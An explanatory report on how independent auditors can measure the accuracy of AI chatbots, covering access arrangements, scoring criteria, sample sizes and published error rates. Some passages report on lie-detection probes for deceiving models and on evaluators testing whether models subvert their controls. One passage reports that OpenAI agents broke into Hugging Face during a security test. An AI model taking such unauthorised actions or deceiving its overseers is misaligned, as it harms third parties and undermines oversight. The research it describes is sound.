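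The lie detectors were much worse at recognising kinds of lie they had not trained on. With full access and all the data, they averaged 0.99 on the familiar kind and 0.67 on others. For one kind, in which a model under pressure picks an answer it would not normally give, the detectors for two of the models did no better than guessing. More data usually made performance on new kinds of lie slightly worse, and more access sometimes did too, probably because the probes had learned the peculiarities of their training examples.

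The "exchange rate" is how much of one resource makes up for a lack of another. Goyal and colleagues draw curves through the combinations of resources that produce an equally good audit. If an auditor can move along a curve by giving up some access and adding queries, the two are exchangeable. In the lie detection task, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers scored 0.90, while 100 transcripts with one hidden layer scored 0.92, so thirty times as much data did not quite make up for a single layer. The rate also depended on the model. For Mistral's model, more data could compensate for the missing layers.

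Such a rate is meant to make room for bargaining, since a company that refuses to reveal its model's internals might agree to more queries. The figures won't transfer directly to a real negotiation, because two of the tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs and the third used lies from a benchmark. A better method might also achieve more with the same resources.

Goyal and colleagues did not test an accuracy audit, so what follows is inference. An error rate is an average over a model's outputs, like the averages behind the fairness gap, which suggests that an accuracy auditor should negotiate for more questions before negotiating for access to the model's internals. Basic statistics supports this too. If a chatbot answers 90% of questions correctly, the 95% margin of error on a random sample of *n* questions is about 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / *n*), or six percentage points for 100 questions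 and two for 1,000. Access to the model's activations would do little to narrow that margin. An auditor who wants an equally precise figure for Scotland needs as many questions about Scotland alone.

This reasoning assumes that the provider is honest. A dishonest one could recognise the auditor's questions and answer them with a better model than the public gets. The nearest parallel is the manipulation task, where the outputs alone were useless, so the auditor would probably want logs or some way to check that the tested model is the one the public uses. Lie detection would be less helpful, because a chatbot that repeats an outdated rule from its training is wrong without lying.

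### Why an API audit may not describe what users see

OpenAI complained that Full Fact had not tested the typical ChatGPT experience, and researchers can measure whether that matters. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put the same 401 multiple-choice questions to ChatGPT's chat window and to OpenAI's API. They used GPT-5.3 Instant, then the default for logged-out users, and the matching API model. They asked each question six times in each interface, three with web search on and three with it off, and collected all 4,812 responses within a week.

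The questions came from two benchmarks, BBQ and SafetyBench. BBQ tests for social bias by describing a situation and asking about the people in it. Often the right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. SafetyBench covers seven categories of safety. In the table, a question counts as inconsistent if the answers from the three attempts weren't all the same.

| Benchmark and setting | Correct: chat window | Correct: API | Inconsistent: chat window | Inconsistent: API |
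|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BBQ, no search** | 79.1% | 81.9% | 14.7% | 13.1% |
| **BBQ, with search** | 75.9% | 77.8% | 21.2% | 19.2% |
| **SafetyBench, no search** | 85.9% | 88.5% | 12.3% | 6.4% |
| **SafetyBench, with search** | 84.4% | 80.6% | 8.4% | 12.8% |

The differences in accuracy between the interfaces are small, and on BBQ they could be due to chance. On SafetyBench they are statistically significant, but the API was more accurate when search was off and the chat window was more accurate when it was on. An auditor therefore cannot correct an API result by adding or subtracting a couple of points.

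Search lowered accuracy in every case, by as much as eight points. Vals AI found that search improved answers about food benefits, but those questions were very different. A BBQ question includes all the information needed to answer it, so searching the web can only add irrelevant material. These results are therefore poor evidence about whether search helps people who are looking up a fact.

The models' answers also vary from one attempt to the next, so some disagreement between the interfaces is expected. Encarnación and colleagues allowed for this by comparing pairs of responses. On BBQ without search, two responses to the same question disagreed 8.9% of the time when both came from the API, 10% when both came from chat, and 13% when one came from each. The gap was similar in the other settings, which suggests that the interface itself makes a modest difference.

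The citations differed much more. For the average question, 4% of the web pages cited by either interface were cited by both, as were 7% of the websites. Some of this difference may be ordinary variation between searches, but an auditor who used the API to check citation support (whether a source backs up the answer) would mostly read pages that the chat interface did not cite. The researchers did not assess the quality of either set of sources.

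Chat responses also included explanations more often than API responses. Without search, 39.1% of the API's SafetyBench responses contained only the chosen option, compared with 1.5% of the chat responses. An explanation can mislead people even when the chosen option is correct, and a test that marks only the option will miss this. The model declined to answer only six times, which is too few to measure abstention well. Those refusals were spread across four questions, three of which it refused on only one attempt.

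These differences come from what the chat product adds to the model, so an auditor who wants to describe the product has to test it through the interface its users see, which is harder. The researchers had to automate web browsers, send their traffic through rotating internet addresses and space out their questions. They tested only the logged-out version, so their results don't include any effect of a user's history and settings on ChatGPT's answers.

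### Permission to test from outside

Collecting answers this way can put a researcher in conflict with the provider. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, have long prohibited customers from extracting output automatically. A provider that enforces such a rule can close the researcher's account, and the possibility of a lawsuit may deter a researcher at a small charity. The risk is small for someone who types in a few dozen ordinary tax questions, but greater for someone who submits the thousands needed to measure an error rate precisely.

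One proposed remedy is a safe harbor, a promise or law that protects researchers who test systems in good faith and follow set rules. Nadine Farid Johnson, policy director of the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, summarises the case 34 experts made in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They argue that because researchers lack legal protection and a proper way to report flaws, many don't report what they find. Others tell only one company about a flaw that affects several. The experts want providers to offer safe harbors and support a central disclosure system. Brundage and colleagues also favour safe harbors, but only for auditors who follow established good practice, so that the protection does not excuse careless or harmful testing.

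Article 40 of the EU's DSA gives some researchers a legal right to data, and it will start to apply to ChatGPT along with the audit duty. Vermeulen and Lemoine describe two routes. Under Article 40(4), officially vetted researchers can request non-public data if their project helps people understand systemic risks or judge the provider's measures against them. They might ask how often ChatGPT searches before it answers health questions, or which sites it cites. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated systems, is already using this route to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries harm news sites.

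The provider can ask the regulator to amend a request that would endanger trade secrets or the security of its service. The project must also concern a systemic risk, so a study of wrong answers about benefits would face the same uncertainty as an audit of those answers.

Article 40(12) covers data that is publicly accessible on the service's interface. Researchers can use it without official vetting, and those at nonprofits qualify. It is unclear how this applies to a chatbot. Posts on a social network already exist when a researcher looks for them, but ChatGPT writes each answer on request and keeps most conversations private. Researchers could reasonably argue that answers available to anyone without an account are public. If a service's terms ban automated collection, they can cite the Commission's fine against X as a precedent. X was fined partly for obstructing researchers' access to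 public data, including through such a ban.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving much deeper access to some outsiders, called "embedded evaluators", who work inside the company for weeks or months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators wanted this access. Apollo, which tests whether AI models deceive or undermine their developers, objects that outsiders often saw only the final version of a model shortly before release, when the company might already have been using earlier versions internally for months. Many risks also depend on the company's controls, which testing a model cannot reveal.

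Anthropic has offered the widest access so far. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for six METR researchers, who have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. METR publishes its own assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

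OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. OpenAI had set out principles for such work two months earlier. One was that the company should have time to fix problems before the findings come out, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, which criminals could exploit, but it is harder to defend for wrong answers, because users would go on relying on them in the meantime.

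Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer pilot, in which six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo also obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which helps readers judge how much weight to give its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that scoped access falls short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access.

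These pilots concern misaligned models and the safeguards against them, not whether ChatGPT or Claude gives people correct answers. But they show that a company can give outsiders access to logs, internal tests and staff while keeping control of its secrets, and an accuracy auditor could ask for similar terms.

The terms of an earlier investigation at OpenAI limited what the investigators could examine. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI fixed the range of dates, and the investigators answered seven agreed questions. The scope excluded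 the company's own investigation, its plans for preventing a repeat, and related incidents during training.

The original plan allowed two days. After the team raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited it back twice and eventually shared about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. The team could not read them all, so it had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that METR itself calls "often-unreliable". It had plenty of computing power, having used about $400,000 of free API credits, but as Goyal and colleagues point out, it could not query the main model involved in the attack.

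OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It limited METR to thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. As a safeguard, METR opened the report with a statement that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR had used a similar statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, but they know more than they would from a report that didn't mention its redactions.

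### Why providers restrict access

Providers have real reasons to be cautious about giving auditors access. The most obvious is to protect trade secrets, since a rival could benefit from learning how a company trained its model or how much computing power it used. Another is security, because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without its safeguards. Even an ordinary API carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used APIs to work out a model's hidden characteristics, extract text from its training data or train a cheaper imitation.

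Users' privacy is probably the hardest problem for an accuracy audit. Real conversations are the best evidence of what people ask, but they include medical worries, debts and family disputes that users never agreed to share with an auditor. An auditor can avoid some of this by writing realistic questions, or by asking the provider for a random sample of conversations with names and other identifying details removed. That removal is difficult when the question itself describes somebody's life.

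Brundage and colleagues propose borrowing solutions from other industries. Auditors can work at the company's offices or on monitored laptops, under confidentiality agreements that make them liable for leaks. Companies negotiating a merger use "clean teams", whose members may see a rival's secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would be an unfair advantage. An audit firm could likewise divide the work so that no one person sees everything. If material is too sensitive to show anybody, the company could have an AI system analyse it and give the auditor a summary. METR has had trouble with unreliable AI analysts, which is a reason to check such summaries carefully.

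Auditors need to keep their test questions secret, because a provider that sees them in advance can train its model to answer them, and the score will then overstate how well the model handles everything else. One way to protect the questions is a secure enclave, a part of a computer chip that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner. The provider's model can answer the questions inside the enclave without the provider seeing the questions or the auditor seeing the model. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but as of January 2026 only on small systems that were not in public use.

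An accuracy auditor can often avoid the most difficult disputes over access by requesting only answers, search records and complaint figures, which reveal much less about how a company builds its models than weights or training data do. If a company refuses to share even these without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors already do.

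## How can an auditor judge whether an AI's answers are good?

The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, tested chatbots on the UK's 2024 general election. Its paper, *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election*, describes ChatGPT's answer on the main campaign finance rules as accurate in general. But ChatGPT gave £7,500 as the threshold for declaring donations to parties, although the threshold had risen to £11,180 in November 2023. The £1,500 it gave for individual candidates was still right.

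An auditor cannot mark this answer without first deciding which qualities count. The table applies eight criteria to it, on the assumption that it came with a link to an official guide from 2022 containing both figures. (The link is invented, but the figures are from the real answer.)

| Criterion | What the auditor asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Factual accuracy** | Are the claims true? | Fail on the party threshold |
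| **Citation support** | Does the linked page back up the claim? | Pass |
| **Source quality** | Is the source competent and open about its interests? | Pass |
| **Timeliness** | Was the answer right on the day? | Fail |
| **Consistency** | Do repeated questions get the same answer? | Unknown from one answer |
| **Expressed uncertainty** | Does the wording show how far to trust it? | Weak: "typically" is no warning that a figure is old |
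| **Abstention** | Does the service decline when it should, and only then? | Pass: public records settle the question |
| **Balance** | Does it treat contested questions fairly? | Not applicable: the thresholds are law |

Auditors should write down the expected answer before they test. Wang and Singh propose a simple template for this in *It Is Time to Develop an Auditing Framework* (2024). Each test item records the question, the value under examination, the expected response and the source that verifies it.

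### Accuracy and timeliness

An auditor can score factual accuracy by checking answers claim by claim, as the CitizenQuery-UK benchmark does. The auditor can then report the share of claims that are right or the share of answers with no errors, and these can differ widely. If every claim has a 97% chance of being right, independently of the others, about 26% of ten-claim answers will contain at least one error. Counting flawed answers therefore penalises long ones, and it treats a slightly wrong share price and a wrong benefit rule as equally bad unless the auditor grades errors by severity.

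Some bad answers contain no false claim that a checker could mark. In *Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin describes asking ChatGPT how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a British tax-free savings account. The real allowance is £20,000. ChatGPT did not correct the mistake and gave advice that might have led a customer to break tax rules. To catch such answers, an auditor has to count failing to correct a false premise as an error.

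Timeliness means that an answer reflects the facts on the day someone asks. To score it, the auditor needs an answer key with dates. Without them, the auditor can pass an outdated answer or fail a correct one. An auditor using a key written in early 2023 would have passed the £7,500 answer and failed a chatbot that gave the correct £11,180. An auditor could reasonably give part marks to an answer that states an old figure, dates it and warns that it may have changed.

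### Citation support

The standard measures of citation support come from Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements about the world that their citations fully support:

*recall = fully supported statements ÷ all statements that need support*

Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany:

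*precision = (F + P) ÷ N*

Here *N* is the number of citations and *F* is the number that fully support their statement. *P* is the number that support only part of their statement, counted only when the statement's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. For example, a statement that cycling is good for the heart and lowers cholesterol might cite one page that supports the first claim and another that supports the second.

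If an answer makes four statements and its citations fully support three of them, recall is 75%. If three of its five citations provide that support and the other two are irrelevant, precision is 60%. An auditor needs both because a chatbot could get high recall by citing every page on the internet. Liu and colleagues combine the two figures in a score called F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 67% in this case.

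The precision rule can penalize careful citation. When one page supports a whole sentence and a second supports half of it, the rule counts the second as redundant. *ALiiCE* (2024), a paper on finer-grained scoring, points out that the second citation may be reasonable. Scoring individual claims instead of sentences avoids this problem but takes more work.

Citation support is not the same as truth, as the link to the 2022 guide shows, but the two tend to go together. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that claims supported by cited pages were more factual than claims that matched none of the pages the service had retrieved. User satisfaction is a much poorer guide to accuracy, and an auditor shouldn't use it as a measure. Across the four AI search engines that Liu and colleagues tested, those whose answers people found more helpful tended to have lower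 citation precision (a correlation of −0.96), though four products are too few to establish a general rule.

### Source quality and undisclosed interests

A page can support a claim and still be a poor source for it. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, an audit of how four chatbots handle news, counts answers that cite foreign state-controlled media or commercial sources. In one example, Claude and Grok cited an ammunition shop when answering a question about liberals' views on gun regulation. Claude had the audit's best average score for source quality, but 41% of its answers contained a factual error.

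Counting categories of source is crude, because a manufacturer may be the best source for its own product's specifications. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, propose a more exact test for undisclosed interests. The auditor answers four yes-or-no questions about each source:

- Does the source have a relationship with the subject of the question, such as ownership or sponsorship?
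- Does the answer adopt the source's claim?
- Would knowing about the relationship change how a reader interprets the claim?
- Does the answer disclose the relationship?

The AI's answer has a material omission if the first three of the four conditions are true and the last is false. A chatbot that recommends a product because of a paid affiliate's review, without mentioning the payment, would fail even if the review supported every claim in the answer. If the auditor cannot tell whether one of the conditions is true, the case stays unresolved, so a lack of evidence about a source never counts as proof of its independence.

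Each question can be answered yes, no or unknown, which makes 81 combinations, and that strict rule leaves 65 of them unresolved. Stopping as soon as one condition rules out an omission would leave only 15 unresolved. So far, Zhou, Xu and colleagues have tested the scheme only on artificial records. Their tests show that the software follows its own rules, but not whether auditors can find paid relationships on the real web, which is probably harder.

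### Consistency, uncertainty and abstention

A consistent service gives materially the same answer to a question on different days and when the question is worded differently. The simplest score is the share of questions on which all its answers agree. But a chatbot that gives the same wrong answer every day is also consistent, so it helps to combine consistency with accuracy. Humanity's First Exam, a test from Google DeepMind, does this by measuring how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*).

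An answer expresses uncertainty well when its stated confidence matches how likely it is to be right. If a service states its confidence as a number, the auditor can use the Brier score, (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer given with 95% confidence scores 0.90, while one given with 60% confidence scores 0.36.

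Chatbots rarely state their confidence as a number, so auditors have to rate it from the wording. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an audit of AI search and research tools, uses a five-point confidence scale and counts an answer as overconfident only if it gets the top rating and presents just one side of a debate. This definition would miss the Scottish maternity grant answer, which was confidently worded but wrong about something that isn't a matter of debate. The BBC/EBU toolkit on AI answers to news questions treats an over-confident tone as a fault in itself, which suits factual questions better. The fault may also be getting harder for users to spot. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) argues that obvious fabrications are easy to catch, but errors in polished, mostly correct answers are not.

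To judge abstention, an auditor needs to measure how often the service declines questions it should decline and how often it declines questions it could have answered. The right level of abstention depends on the product. NeevaAI, one of the search engines Liu and colleagues tested, gave no AI answer to 22.7% of queries, compared with under 0.5% for each of the others. It displayed its answers on an ordinary search results page, so a user who got no AI answer still had a list of links, which a chat window would not have provided.

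### Balance

For debate questions, Venkit and colleagues label each statement as for, against or neutral. They call an answer one-sided if it has no statements for or no statements against. A computer can apply this rule to thousands of answers, but an answer can pass with only one weak sentence for the other side.

Forum AI tests balance with pairs of opposite prompts, such as one that presents voter ID laws as protecting democracy and one that presents them as threatening it. ChatGPT agreed with whichever version it received, and Grok took the right-wing position both times. Claude and Gemini discussed each framing without endorsing it. This method is appealing because the auditor can see that ChatGPT's view changed with the prompt without knowing the right answer about voter ID. It would be unsuitable for settled facts, on which a good chatbot should take a side. The Media and Journalism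 Research Center's *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human Rights Topics* instead relies on experts in different countries, and measures neutrality, balance and tone as well as factual accuracy.

### Full Fact's benchmark

In October 2026, Full Fact published the first results of a benchmark that applies several of these criteria together. Its team asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, and staff scored the answers by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The benchmark covered five models, according to the Disrupts trade report *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*.

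Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* sets out five criteria:

- **Factuality:** the claims are verifiably accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- **Transparency:** the chatbot communicates uncertainty, credits high-quality sources, admits its limitations and separates fact from opinion.
- **Timeliness:** the information is current, and the chatbot recognises when its knowledge may be out of date.
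- **Consistency:** the answer stays materially the same over time and across different wordings.
- **Civic responsibility:** answers on democratically important questions are balanced, avoid amplifying misinformation and support informed participation.

Full Fact has no separate criterion for declining to answer. Its transparency criterion, as worded, covers whether a chatbot cites good sources but not whether the cited page supports the claim.

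On many questions the models were accurate and reliable, and none repeated the central piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. The most common weaknesses involved time and place. Chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed changes to a policy or figure. Several gave rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, the same kind of mistake as in the maternity grant answer. They also credited their sources unevenly. In a handful of cases they were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

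Human scoring is a strength of Full Fact's audit because a fact-checker can see that an answer about England is misleading for someone in Wales, even if every sentence is true of England. Full Fact also published its questions, model answers and analysis, so others can dispute individual marks. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, Full Fact says it wants to give the public an independent assessment of which AI tools they can trust. The audit's 22 questions are enough to reveal a pattern of faults but far too few to rank the tools.

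### How many questions are enough?

Suppose an auditor puts 300 randomly chosen questions to a chatbot and 30 of the answers are wrong. The usual formula gives a 95% margin of:

*1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 300) = 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points*

The chatbot's error rate on questions of this kind therefore probably lies between 6.6% and 13.4%. If a rival gets 42 of 300 wrong, or 14%, its range is 10.1% to 17.9%. To compare the two, the auditor adds the squares of the two margins of error and takes the square root, which gives a margin of 5.2 points for the difference between the error rates. The difference is only four points, so the auditor cannot conclude that one service is more accurate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, the auditor would need about 1,000 questions for each service.

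That calculation assumes that each service got its own set of questions. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends giving both services the same set and comparing them question by question, because questions that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. If both chatbots got about 20 of the same questions wrong, the correlation between their scores would be 0.5 and the margin of error on the gap would shrink to 3.7 points. The auditor would then have just enough evidence to conclude that the first chatbot was better.

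Readers should also check what a sample size refers to. Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* analyses 300 answers, which came from asking three chatbots the same 100 questions. A 10% error rate for one of those chatbots would therefore have a margin of error of 5.9 percentage points, based on 100 answers, rather than the 3.4 points that 300 answers would give.

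### Why 22 questions asked daily are still 22 questions

Asking 22 questions every day for ten weeks produces 1,540 answers per chatbot. If those were answers to 1,540 different questions, a 10% error rate would have a margin of error of only 1.5 percentage points. But a chatbot that gets a question wrong on Monday will often get it wrong on Tuesday too, so the second answer adds little information.

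Miller separates the two sources of chance variation. Questions differ in difficulty, and a model's answers to the same question differ from one attempt to the next. For *n* questions with *K* answers each:

*variance of the score = (variance between questions + variance within questions / K) / n*

More repetition shrinks only the second part. More questions shrink both.

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five attempts at each, to measure how much repetition narrows the margin of error. On average, the models passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the margin by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. Treating every attempt as a separate question would have produced margins about half as wide as they should be.

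The same paper uses a formula that converts repeated answers into an equivalent number of separate questions:

*effective questions = nK / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)*

ρ (rho) is the correlation between answers to the same question. It is 0 if every attempt is independent and 1 if the answers are always equally right or wrong. The median in the programming study was 0.74. At that value, Full Fact's 1,540 answers provide about as much information as 29 separate questions, and the margin of error on a 10% error rate is roughly 11 percentage points. The correlation may be different for civic questions, but at the study's lowest and highest values, 0.59 and 0.95, the answers would still be equivalent to only 37 and 23 questions. Even these figures are generous to the benchmark, because the formula assumes random questions and Full Fact chose its own.

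Only repeated tests can measure how consistent an AI's answers are. A single test on a Sunday could have missed an answer that was right on Monday. Repetition also guards against reading too much into one run. *evalci* (2026), which describes a statistical software library, warns that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. NIST's *New Report*, from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a test's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Full Fact's daily repetition gives a precise measure of accuracy on its own questions, but a very imprecise one of accuracy on similar questions.

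### Human and AI judges

More questions do not help if the judges are unreliable. Simple agreement between two raters can be misleading when most answers are right. If each rater marks 10% of answers as wrong at random, they will agree 82% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

In this example, the raters agree on 90% of answers but have a kappa of only 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

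Zhou, Xu and colleagues recommend that at least two trained people label each case independently, without seeing each other's decisions or any AI scores. The labelers should be able to mark a case as unresolved. The auditor should report how often they agreed before anyone settled their differences.

People cannot mark every answer by hand, so some audits use a model as the judge. CitizenQuery-UK, which has about a thousand times as many questions as Full Fact's benchmark, uses one for scoring. Venkit and colleagues used one for about 80,000 decisions on whether a source supported a statement. On 100 such decisions that people checked, the judge's correlation with the human labels was 0.62, which the researchers call moderate. The correlation was 0.72 for ratings of how confident an answer sounds. Forum AI calibrated its judges until they agreed with an expert consensus 86% of the time. Such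 a figure can overstate how well a judge detects errors, because if 30% of answers contained an error, a judge that passed every answer would still agree with the experts on 70%.

An AI judge's mistakes can shift the result as well as blur it. Say that 10% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and that the judge catches 80% of those but also flags 10% of the right answers. It will report an error rate of 17%, and over half of the answers it flags will be fine. More questions would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong figure. The remedy is to have people check a random sample, estimate how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, and correct the total:

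*true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)*

Automatic scorers often raise false alarms. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) tested an early scorer against human labels and found that about a third of the citations it flagged as irrelevant were acceptable. The scorer also could not recognise partial support. Newer scorers are probably better, but auditors still need to test them on the task at hand.

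### Scores that reward the wrong behaviour

Two chatbots might each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 20, one might guess and get five right while the other declines to answer. An auditor who scores them by the share of all questions answered correctly would rank the guesser higher, 85% to 80%, even though it gave 15 false answers. Counting only the questions each chatbot chose to answer would put the cautious one first with 100%, but a useless chatbot that answered only the ten easiest questions would get the same score.

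A penalty for wrong answers discourages guessing. If a right answer earns one point, an abstention nothing and a wrong answer −*k*, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *k* / (1 + *k*). A penalty of 1 puts this threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 puts it at 90%. With a penalty of 1, the guesser scores 70 and the cautious chatbot 80. The value of *k* reflects a judgement about how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, so it should vary with the subject. To discourage needless refusals, the auditor can also cap them. China's security assessment, for example, allows services to refuse no more than 5% of harmless questions.

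Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, raise a different worry about focusing on accuracy, which they call the accuracy paradox. A chatbot that is usually right may earn so much trust that people stop checking its answers, and its remaining errors then do more damage. They argue for this but don't test it experimentally. They want services to express uncertainty as well as be accurate.

Another problem with publishing questions is that a chatbot may find the answers online, even if the provider doesn't train its model on them. In Full Fact's trial earlier in 2026, every model that had treated a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window as real corrected itself once the fact check was online. This helps people who ask about the picture, but chatbots could find the model answers to the 22 benchmark questions in the same way. If scores improve in the next report, Full Fact will need new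 questions to find out whether the chatbots have improved more generally.

According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, a testing programme that NIST, a US government agency, announced in July 2026 keeps its questions secret from model developers. This secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for mistakes or bias. An auditor could compromise by publishing each round's questions afterwards and writing new ones for the next.

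### Who decides what is accurate?

On political questions, some people distrust the auditor as much as the chatbot. The obvious response is to test only verifiable facts. The threshold for declaring a donation, for example, is on public record, so people who disagree about party funding can still agree on the figure. Anyone can check the answer key, so they don't have to trust the auditor's politics. Audit firms and regulators also don't have to judge whether a policy is good.

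An chatbot's measured error rate depends on which questions the auditor chooses, even when the marking of every answer is beyond dispute. For example, if a chatbot gets 5% of tax questions and 25% of immigration questions wrong, a test with four tax questions for every immigration question gives it an error rate of 9%, while the reverse mix gives 21%.

An audit's results also depend on the kind of user the auditor imitates. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that the company, which tracks false claims in the news, tests chatbots as three kinds of user: an innocent one, one who asks leading questions, and one who is trying to produce propaganda. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but a score combining all three would not describe what happens when a typical person asks a neutral question.

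Sometimes the standard is in dispute. Wang and Singh had two versions of ChatGPT write stories and poems about people in different occupations, then counted the female pronouns. The proportions closely matched the real workforce. For example, 10% of the older version's stories about drivers used female pronouns, and 8.1% of drivers were women. Wang and Singh considered several standards, including an even split and the actual make-up of each occupation. They judged that ChatGPT failed because its pronouns weren't evenly split, but it would have passed if they had used the actual make-up of each occupation as the standard.

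Forum AI's audit shows how much a result can depend on the auditor's standards. It is best known for finding that 90% of chatbot answers about the US midterm elections had a factual error, a political lean or a poor source. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% contained a factual error. So more than half of all the answers were faulted only for balance or sources, which depend most on the auditor's judgement. Forum AI used experts from both main parties to define its standards, which should help, but critics of chatbots have not agreed on one auditor. Welborn's *Artificial Ignorance* (2026), on the conservative site Hot Air, promotes a rival test in which the group Just Facts accuses leading chatbots of political falsehoods.

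The selection of questions can skew a single overall score, but that is a weak reason to reject factual testing, because an answer that gives the wrong donation threshold is wrong no matter who chose the question. Auditors can draw questions at random from those users really ask, or invite political opponents to propose equal numbers. They can also report accuracy separately from balance and break the results down by topic, so a reader who thinks the test had too many immigration questions can look at the tax results alone.

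## What have independent tests found about accuracy?

Published error rates for AI chatbots range from under 5% to over 80%, and a team at Stanford University recorded both in one study. The rates vary mostly because tests ask different questions and mark the answers differently. Recent chatbots with web search are usually right on clear factual questions. They do much worse when the question contains a mistake, and tests in 2025 found that they often cited their sources badly.

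### News tests from 2025

In early 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight AI search tools could identify news articles from excerpts. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers and asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address (*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Columbia Journalism Review). They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

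ChatGPT Search answered all 200 of its queries, getting 28% completely right and 57% completely wrong, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). Perplexity did best but was wrong on 37%. The tools tended to guess when they should have declined, and the paid versions gave confident wrong answers more often than the free ones. Some tools invented web addresses or linked to copies of an article on other sites.

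Few people paste a paragraph into a chatbot and ask who published it, so the 57% figure is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT got other facts wrong. The figure matters more to publishers, who want readers to reach their sites.

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) measures how often chatbots repeat false claims. In August 2025, NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on ten false claims from the news, asking about each claim as each of its three usual kinds of user, including a propagandist. The chatbots repeated the claim in 35% of their answers, up from 18% in August 2024. Over the same period, the share of prompts they did not answer fell from 31% to zero.

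In the same figures, the share of responses that corrected the false claim also rose, from 51% in August 2024 to 65% a year later. Correct and false answers both became more common because the chatbots stopped refusing to answer. Among the prompts they answered, the false share rose from 26% to 35%, which is much less than a doubling.

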